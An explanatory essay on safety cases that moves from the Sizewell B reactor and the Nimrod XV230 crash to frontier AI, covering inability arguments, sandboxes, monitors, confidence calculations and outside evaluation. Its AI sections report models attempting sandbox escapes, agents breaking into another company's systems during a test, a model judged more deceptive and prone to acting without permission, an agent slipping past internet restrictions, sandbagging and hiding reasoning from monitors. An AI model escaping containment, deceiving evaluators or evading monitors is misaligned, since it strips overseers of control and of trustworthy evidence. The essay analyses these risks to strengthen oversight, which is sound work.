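A fixed limit on claims is a crude response to Strigini's tradeoff. It removes most of the incentive to gather evidence for ever stronger claims, since evidence beyond a certain point can only raise confidence in a claim of 10⁻⁴. The limit will sometimes be too strict for a very simple program. But that usually means adding another protection system, which is better than risking a reactor that fails to shut down because of a false claim.

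Operators still find the production leg difficult. When ONR assessed a later reactor design, it reported significant shortfalls in how the supplier had produced its main software platform, but judged the programme of work to address them suitable. That design also had a hardware-based secondary protection system.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot air duct in the lower fuselage. The crew couldn't get to the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no fire suppression system.

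The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009. Its executive summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the accident to three design decisions. The original manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace extended the hot air system in about 1979 and added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

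The safety case was the best chance to find these flaws before they killed anyone. Three organisations worked on it between 2001 and 2005:

- BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases.
- The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third.
- QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlapped, and the fire hazard from the duct, number H73, was in both. At handover meetings in 2004, according to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not reveal how many hazards it had left open.

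The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable", which it plainly was not. Haddon-Cave said in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the final sign-off took place during a slide presentation on a warm afternoon.

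Haddon-Cave found that most of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case then became a paperwork exercise.

Thirty years of flying supports a much weaker claim than people drew from it. By the formula that Littlewood and Strigini used for software, an observer who knows only that a system has run for 30 years without a certain kind of failure should give it a 75% chance of another ten years without one. Even this figure assumes that the aircraft and its use stayed the same, but the refuelling equipment was only about 16 years old when the team finished the case, the fleet was flying more intensively than before, and the aircraft were ageing.

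There had also been warnings. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

### Bulk, haste and checking

The Nimrod safety case looks at first like a good example of complexity making a case less trustworthy. The military cases that Haddon-Cave criticised were long, repetitive and obscure. *Safety Case Development* had warned that the sheer volume of low-level analysis can jeopardise the clarity of the main argument. But most of the failures in this case had other causes, and a shorter document would have prevented only some of them:

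| What went wrong | Would a shorter document have helped? |
|---|---|
| BAE Systems rushed its analysis and left hazards open | No, because the work was unfinished |
| BAE Systems did not reveal the number of open hazards | Only if the summary had to state it |
| QinetiQ signed without reading the reports | Perhaps, since short reports are easier to read |
| The project team rated H73 "Tolerable" | Probably not, because it made an unsound judgement |
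| Hardly any of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew the case existed | Only if someone had given it to them |

None of these failures depended on a subtle argument. A reader with no knowledge of aircraft would have found the problem by counting the open hazards. The people who prepared the safety case also hadn't added evidence to reach a more optimistic claim, because they had assumed the claim from the start. Nimrod therefore provides little evidence about Strigini's first proposition.

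The Nimrod case offers more support for his view of expert judgement. When the project team rated H73 "Tolerable", it replaced missing analysis with an opinion that Haddon-Cave considered flawed and unrealistic. Others then relied on that opinion because of who had given it. Each of the three organisations could take comfort from the involvement of the other two, so the case had passed far fewer checks than it appeared to. As with argument legs that share an assumption, adding reviewers who don't read the case adds little diversity.

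Incentives to cut costs explain much of the haste. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* describes a 3% budget cut over three years, assumed efficiency savings of 3% a year, and a goal of reducing the defence logistics organisation's output costs by 20%. A 1998 report on the Nimrod had already warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands.

Incentives also made some military safety cases longer. In his speech, Haddon-Cave says that consultants often made their documents long to justify their invoices and to make a satisfying "thud". If he is right, the length depends partly on who pays for a case and why, so a page limit alone would not address the cause.

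The two British cases also differ in who could withhold approval. At Sizewell, the inspectorate could prevent fuel from being loaded into the reactor until it was satisfied. The Nimrods kept flying during the nearly four years it took to write their case, and the project team that accepted BAE Systems' work was also the company's customer and wrote the last phase itself.

### The remedy of shorter cases

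Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep safety cases but write them differently. He summed up his advice in the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. Each type of aircraft would have one concise case for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks. The services and their regulator would write the case themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

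He also proposed the name "Risk Case", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. The military standard defined a safety case in the usual way, as a structured argument. He suggested replacing this definition with "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable).

This is good advice for a reader who has to find the few hazards that matter. Two of his twelve criticisms of military safety cases are that they bury major hazards among trivial ones and that their language is hard to understand. He has seen argument diagrams several yards long and warns of a "false comfort in complexity".

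A drawback of the new definition is that it leaves out the argument. "Reasonable confirmation" could mean a senior officer's signature, which would shorten the document by relying more on unexplained judgement. In his inquiry into railway safety after the 1999 Ladbroke Grove crash, Lord Cullen suggested a safer way to shorten a case, which is to describe the methods used and point to where the details are, so that readers can still check anything they doubt.

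Lord Cullen's inquiry had already heard many of the same complaints. Witnesses described bureaucratic railway safety cases that were written by outside consultants and audited by following paper trails. One former inspector of railways said that people seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. The Nimrod team was working on its own case when Cullen's inquiry reported, so publishing good advice had not been enough to prevent these problems.

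In a statement in December 2009, Haddon-Cave noted that the Ministry of Defence had accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). These included a new approach to safety cases and an independent military airworthiness authority. The Military Aviation Authority's manual for military aircraft, *MASSC*, did not keep the new name for safety cases, but its chapter on common pitfalls uses the Nimrod as an example. ONR's guide for nuclear inspectors also includes the Nimrod shortcomings. This shows that regulators took the criticism seriously, but not that later safety cases improved.

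### Whether arguing for safety creates bias

A more basic objection is that the task itself pushes engineers towards the wrong answer, because people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of safety cases on these grounds. According to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020), she suggested in 2011 that safety cases may do harm even if their cost is ignored.

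The Nimrod fits her criticism well. Haddon-Cave says that people writing military safety cases tended to argue that a system was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, and he calls these safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies. He makes a similar complaint about goal structuring notation, a common way to draw an argument as a diagram. It starts from the goal of showing that the system is safe, so the people drawing the diagram know from the start what it has to prove.

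The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" came from its flying record, not from the format of its safety case. The engineers who wrote it would probably have ticked boxes on a checklist with as little thought. The accident shows that a safety case can fail to correct a bias, but not that writing one made the bias worse.

Habli and colleagues develop safety case methods at the University of York, so they have a professional interest in the answer. They say some criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Their main reply is that safety cases should be judged by whether they work better than the alternatives, including detailed standards for each industry.

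Tim Kelly, who helped to develop safety case methods at York, defended them by arguing that people make assumptions and judgements whether or not they write them down. In his slides, Kelly (2011) points out that developers know more about their products than regulators do, and that implicit arguments make it hard to judge whether the evidence is complete. Outsiders can at least challenge an argument that is written down.

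That reply depends on somebody challenging the safety case. Kelly himself has complained that companies often have people who can write a safety case but nobody who can challenge one. Haddon-Cave agrees with both points, calling safety cases invaluable when used properly and a "comfort blanket" when not.

Assurance 2.0 builds the challenge into the method through its defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest that assessors might commission their own analyses or write a separate statement of their conclusions. Gao and colleagues tried something similar for a reactor protection system. They built an argument around what an assessor would want to know, in this case whether failures in the systems that feed signals to the protection system could stop it from acting. The argument's main claim need not appear in the developer's case, so the assessor doesn't have to follow the developer's reasoning.

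These changes make sense, but a company can also turn a search for doubts into paperwork, especially if the same person writes the case and the objections. The best protection is probably to give the search to people who gain from finding a problem, or at least lose nothing by it.

To measure the effect directly, researchers could give several teams the same design with planted hazards, ask half to argue that it is safe and half to list the ways it could kill someone, then count the hazards each group finds. The experiment would also test whether calling the document a "Risk Case" makes any difference.

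### How often safety cases prove right

Haddon-Cave investigated the Nimrod because it crashed. He didn't compare its safety case with those for aircraft that had no accidents, some of which may have been just as bad. His twelve shortcomings describe military safety cases generally, but he doesn't say in the speech how many cases had each one. The inquiry is good evidence of how this case failed, and it shows that an independent adviser's signature doesn't guarantee that anybody has read the document. It can't show how common such failures are.

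Sizewell B has the opposite problem, because the absence of an accident is weak evidence that its claim was correct. Suppose a safety case claims a pfd of 10⁻⁴ for a protection system that faces one real demand a year, but the true figure is 10⁻³. The system would still have a 97% chance of getting through 30 years without a failure, compared with 99.7% if the claim were true. An observer could hardly tell the two apart from the history of one reactor.

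A hundred such reactors would produce 3,000 demands in 30 years. The chance of no failures would be 74% if the claim were true and 5% if it were ten times too optimistic. That would be a useful test, but no country has 100 reactors with the same software and comparable safety cases.

Gao and colleagues give two other examples of accidents in which experts had identified a hazard but misjudged how bad it could be, as happened with the duct on the Nimrod. At Three Mile Island, the American reactor that partly melted down in 1979, the safety analysis had treated a small leak of coolant as less serious than a large one, but the small leak turned out to have worse results. At Fukushima in 2011, the designers had built a seawall against tsunamis, but the waves reached 13 to 14 metres, much higher than they expected.

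These examples have the same bias as the Nimrod case, since people study analyses that failed. To estimate how often safety cases prove right, researchers would need a list of cases drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. Very little such work seems to exist. Habli and colleagues found almost no serious research on whether safety cases have net value, and rated the evidence as poor. The main review they discuss, by Rinehart, relied on earlier literature and on what practitioners said about their own work. Reports of large projects that used safety cases successfully were little more than detailed anecdotes.

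Habli and colleagues partly explain why it is hard to get good evidence that safety cases work. Nobody will pay to develop a system twice to compare two methods, and the effect of a safety case depends heavily on the organisation that writes it. They add that few other safety activities have good evidence either, so a company that abandoned safety cases for lack of evidence wouldn't have a proven method to switch to.

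The smaller predictions in a safety case would be much easier to check than the top claim. They include how often components fail, how long repairs take and how many software errors remain, all of which operators can check within a few years. ONR already expects operators to keep hardware histories so that they can monitor reliability claims, and to document software errors that appear in service. If ONR compared these records with the original safety cases, it could find out which kinds of estimate tend to be optimistic, and by how much, without waiting for an accident.

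## Safety cases for frontier AI

Nuclear operators can check the smaller predictions in a safety case against years of maintenance records. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have no comparable records, and each new model may do things the last one couldn't. They still have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release and, since 2026, whether it is safe enough to keep training it.

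### Arguing that a model can't do the harm

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what an early safety case might look like. Its illustrative risk limit is a one in ten million chance per year that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people.

No company could show this by waiting to see what happens. By the arithmetic used for the shutdown computer, 95% confidence would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The sketch therefore uses an inability argument, which says that the model couldn't cause so much harm even if it tried:

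1. Experts work out which capabilities a model would need to cause a catastrophe, and set a red line for each.
2. The company tests the model and finds that it crosses none of them.
3. The model therefore can't cause the catastrophe.

This is a good argument by Strigini's standards because it is short and doesn't require anyone to guess what the model would choose to do or whether its safeguards would hold. Judgement is needed to choose the red lines and to decide whether the testers found everything the model can do. Users may later make the model more capable by giving it better instructions or tools. The sketch allows for a year of such improvements, after which the company has to write a new case.

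Many developers already test their models against capability thresholds. Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety case based on these tests also needs an argument that models below the thresholds are safe enough.

Most arguments weaken gradually. If the simulated demands for the shutdown computer turn out to be slightly unrealistic, the regulator lowers her confidence a little. But when a model crosses a red line, the claim that it lacks the capability is false, and further tests can't make it true. The company also can't fall back on the old argument, as it could with a simple statistical argument for a weaker claim.

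Buhl and colleagues expected companies to shift to arguing either that effective safeguards are in place or that the model won't use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. They added that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of such models.

### After the model crosses the line

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. A High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical model could create unprecedented ones. Before OpenAI deploys a High model, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development.

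In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A few weeks earlier, hundreds of its AI agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, partly to collect more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page later described the finished model's cybersecurity capabilities as critical.

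The company could no longer make an inability argument for cybersecurity. It might still claim, as before, that the risk is acceptable, but that claim is more optimistic when the model is more dangerous. Strigini described companies that make their arguments more complex to claim more, but AI developers can end up with more complex arguments just to keep making the same claim.

The new argument has to combine several layers of protection. Anthropic, another developer, disclosed that its Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what a model can reach. If ordinary work resembled those tests, the chance of at least one attempt in 100 runs would be 78%, so the argument could not rely on the model's good behaviour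 alone.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the sandbox stops 99% of attempts and monitors catch 95% of the escapes before they do harm. A million runs would then produce 15,000 attempts and 150 escapes, of which the monitors would fail to catch seven or eight in time. That last figure assumes that the sandbox and monitors fail independently. A model clever enough to find a hole in the sandbox might also be good at avoiding the monitors, and if the monitors missed every escape, the number would be 150.

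Each step also needs a different kind of evidence, and leaves a different question to judgement:

| Step in the argument | Evidence the company can collect | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely tries to do harm | Alignment tests | Whether it behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test |
| The sandbox holds | Deliberate attacks on it | Whether the attackers tried every route |
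| Monitors catch escapes in time | Alarms and staged violations | Whether a new kind of misbehaviour would look like the known kinds |
| Any remaining harm is tolerable | Records of past attacks | How much damage a new kind of attack could do |

OpenAI increasingly uses models to check other models. For example, teams of its strongest models attack its sandboxes. This probably finds more holes than people would alone, but it works only if the attacking models use their full ability. OpenAI lists deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, in its framework as a possible risk that it is still learning to measure.

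Monitoring is partly automatic too. According to Help Net Security, programs inspect the model's internal activity at each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A fast-moving group of agents could do a lot in the hour before a pause.

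OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains how the balance between layers changes from training to deployment. During training, the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Alignment becomes more important as a model gets more access during deployment. OpenAI should have more evidence about the model's behaviour by then, but the case for deployment still depends heavily on alignment, the layer it trusted least during training.

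### A small argument with seven uncertain parts

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate confidence in an inability argument, which should be the easier kind. They used Assurance 2.0, which requires deductive steps and written defeaters, and started from a published template for cybersecurity.

The template's main claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two subclaims support it. The first is that the model wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards. The second is that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack, which is much harder to support because nobody can test a model for an attack that nobody has thought of.

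The template therefore relies on detecting such attacks after release and responding to them. Barrett and colleagues work out a possible plan, in which the company detects a new kind of attack and takes the model offline within seven days. Their argument is that no new kind of attack has ever cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection, so one that uses AI won't either. They made up these details to illustrate the method and don't claim that the argument is strong.

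The seven-day claim has three parts, each with its own evidence and a side-claim about whether that evidence is good enough. A seventh statement says that the three stages follow each other without delay. The researchers assumed these confidences:

| Statement | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 60% | 80% |
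| The company updates its safety case within five more days | 90% | 90% |
| It takes the model offline within one more day | 80% | 70% |
| There are no delays between the stages | – | 80% |

Multiplying all seven confidence levels gives about 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. The doubts add up to 150%, which would make the confidence minus 50%, so the researchers set it to zero.

They then calculated that, for 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven statements. The whole safety case is much larger than this fragment. With fifty such statements, each would need about 99.9%.

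Such confidence seems hard to justify, partly because some of the statements are forecasts about how people will behave under pressure. One defeater in the study is that managers might ignore the shutdown procedure to keep the system running. Another is that some attacks have gone undetected for many weeks, which makes even the assumed 60% figure for detection within one day look optimistic.

The calculation is also too pessimistic in some ways. If detection took two days and updating the safety case took four, the company would still meet the seven-day limit, but the method counts a missed first deadline as a failure of the whole argument. It also treats the statements as independent, though Barrett and colleagues note that the same staff and budget might support all three stages. Bloomfield and Rushby's newer formulas might raise the 17%, but they wouldn't help predict how quickly a company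 would notice an attack it had never seen before.

Assurance 2.0 also asks assessors to estimate the risk from any doubt that remains. Here the remaining doubt is that an unknown kind of attack might go undetected, so assessors would have to estimate the damage from an attack they can't describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that less depends on foreseeing each attack.

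They also describe a choice that closely resembles Strigini's tradeoff. A developer can claim that a model poses no cyber risk and accept lower confidence in the argument, or claim only that the chance of losses above some amount is below some percentage and possibly have more confidence in that. They left comparing the two for later work.

The study also proposes a score for deciding which defeater to investigate first. With equal weights, it adds the chance that the defeater is right to the confidence gained by refuting it, then divides the sum by the effort required. Undetected attacks score 1.38 and the ignored shutdown procedure scores 0.85. The confidence gained hardly affects this result, since undetected attacks would still score 1.25 and come first if refuting that defeater gained nothing. The researchers recommend checking how much the weights matter, but multiplying the chance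 by the gain would be a more sensible starting point than adding them.

### Fifty experts from one model

Barrett and colleagues had neither the time nor the contacts to assemble a panel of human experts, so they simulated one. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

The experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model with training data up to October 2023. The researchers gave them 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and used a setting that made their answers more varied. The panel had up to five rounds, but stopped early if the standard deviation of its answers fell below 10 percentage points. Copies whose answers changed least between rounds counted for more in the final estimate.

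To test the panel, the researchers used 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. They report that the panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, who sometimes had more than six months of extra news to go on. They then asked the panel how likely it was that each of eight defeaters in the cybersecurity template would hold up. The ± figures show how much the estimate varied over ten runs:

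| Defeater | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Data held by attackers undermine the evaluation | 73% ± 4% |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% ± 6% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% ± 5% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% ± 5% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut models down | 67% ± 6% |
| Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure | 66% ± 4% |
| Nobody can fully see how others enhance the model | 62% ± 7% |
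| Models scheme and get round fine-tuning | 19% ± 5% |

Taken at face value, these numbers badly weaken the safety case. The chance that all eight defeaters are wrong can't exceed 27%, because the first has a 73% chance of being right. If the defeaters were independent, that chance would be about one in 3,700. The researchers expected further work on the case to deal with most of them. The calculation that gave 17% used assumed figures throughout, not these estimates.

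The panel's answers were fairly repeatable, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage over human judgement, but repeatable answers can still be consistently wrong. The 50 copies learned from the same data, so they probably share many of the same mistakes, and telling one to be an economist doesn't give it an economist's experience.

Under a standard formula, if the errors of 50 experts have a correlation of ρ, averaging their answers reduces the error as much as averaging the answers of 50 / (1 + 49ρ) independent experts. That is about two experts if the correlation is 0.5, and 1.1 if it is 0.9. The study doesn't estimate the correlation.

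The procedure also encourages agreement. Each copy sees the others' answers, the process ends when the answers are close enough, and copies that stick to their answers get more weight. Human Delphi panels have some of the same problems, but their members have different experience.

On the Metaculus questions, the panel's answers tended to be more spread out when it was wrong. The p-value was 0.053, so if there were no real connection, a difference at least that large would appear by chance about one time in 19. At best, this suggests that a company should trust the panel less when its members disagree, though they could still agree on a wrong answer about a shutdown procedure.

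The calibration result is less impressive than it sounds, because the panel also gave less extreme probabilities than the Metaculus forecasters. A panel can be well calibrated and still be poor at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, like a forecaster who always gives the average chance of rain. The estimates for the defeaters are also hard to distinguish. Seven of the eight lie between 62% and 73%, so a second run could easily rank them differently.

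Some of the estimates are also hard to judge right or wrong. "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring", as the study's table words it, doesn't specify an event or a date. Cooke's method of scoring human experts suggests a better test, in which researchers ask the panel about cybersecurity facts that they can look up but it hasn't seen, such as how long particular attacks went undetected. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o-mini and might do well, but copies of a stronger model would still tend to make the same mistakes.

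### OpenAI's proposal for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express). This is an unusual use of safety cases, since *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. A safety case for training has a narrower claim, that the next part of the run won't do unacceptable harm. But the model keeps changing during the run, so the evidence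 comes from an earlier version, as it does for a self-driving car after a software update.

The technical part of the case covers three layers:

- Alignment: developers repair training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises when it is being tested. Automated graders can't see the model's written reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to hide its intentions there.
- Containment: developers attack their own sandboxes using versions of the model from the run, and store records of its actions where nobody can alter them.
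- Monitoring: if nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a review process in which another member of staff writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the safety case and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and a new problem that might invalidate it triggers a plan to pause the affected runs.

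Some of these rules remove judgement when it is least reliable. An automatic pause doesn't depend on a tired engineer deciding whether an alarm is serious. The written dissent is also a good idea, because its author has to engage with the argument, whereas QinetiQ's representatives could sign off the Nimrod case without reading it. But a few senior people still decide whether all the layers together are enough, and their company loses time and money if they say no, while at Sizewell an outside inspectorate could withhold its consent.

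The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines and thinks they would be a big improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out. But he doubts that meeting all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. His worry about their reliance on lists is fair, because somebody still has to argue that the list leaves out nothing important. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That would help with the lack of records, since blocked attempts are much more common than disasters.

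Anthropic had promised something similar for misalignment. Its policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, calls for an "affirmative case" that identifies the "most immediate and relevant risks" and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. The wording does not specify which risks are relevant or what level is acceptable, which are two of the hardest judgements.

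### Outside review

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models and safeguards and complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz describes the arrangements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether a model could secretly work against its developers. It will assess four claims:

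1. Training did not give the model incentives to subvert its developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend on the fourth. If a model can hide its reasoning, a clean record may mean only that nobody noticed a problem. The shutdown computer had the same weakness, because a faulty test oracle would pass every response.

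Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is subversive, and is 80% sure that the tests could reveal subversion. However many tests the model passes, her estimate can't fall below about 2.2%, because a subversive model would pass every time if the tests couldn't reveal it. If she were 95% sure that the tests could reveal it, the limit would be about 0.6%. Apollo could therefore learn more by planting known examples of hidden subversion and checking whether the monitors find them than by running more tests of the same kind.

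Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. These terms seem reasonable for a company with secrets to protect, but Mowshowitz complains that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

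Two weeks later, OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building models beyond agreed thresholds. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

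A common measure would make it harder for a company to choose whichever threshold suits it. But OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture gains from letting a model reason step by step. A model could therefore become more dangerous without triggering a new safety case. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI's published perplexity figures are based on its internal code, and that outsiders can't verify them.

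### Better decisions or false comfort

Buhl and colleagues think that writing out an explicit argument helps developers and outsiders find gaps in a risk assessment. They also like that a company can use whatever evidence suits a new model. Barrett and colleagues similarly thought that calculating overall percentages improved their safety case, even though they didn't trust the results. For example, writing down the seven-day plan raises the question of whether managers would really switch the model off.

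Buhl and colleagues cite critics who say that safety cases give a false sense of assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write and review. Asianet Newsable reports a related argument from David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches before he resigned. He argued that current tests can't guarantee safe behaviour after deployment, and that learning from mistakes after release "guarantees periodic failures". He is only one former employee, but he knew the reports well. A neatly structured safety case could make the same tests look more conclusive to a board that has never seen how the tests work.

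In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. This was OpenAI's most cautious public decision that year and probably the right one, but it required only a comparison of test results with the previous model. It doesn't show that a safety case would have led to a better decision.

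The benefit of a safety case is clearer in another incident that month, when an agent in training slipped through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. If a safety case had claimed that the restrictions were complete, the claim would have been false, however well argued. But the safety case would have shown which other training runs relied on the same restrictions, so staff would have known which ones to pause.

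OpenAI now says that frontier training should take place without live internet access. Like the second protection system at Sizewell, this helps a safety case by reducing what anyone has to claim. The company has to show only that a half-trained model can't reach the internet, which engineers can test by trying to break out, and no longer has to show that the model would behave well there. The same solution is much less practical after release, because many customers want a model that can use the internet and work on their computers.
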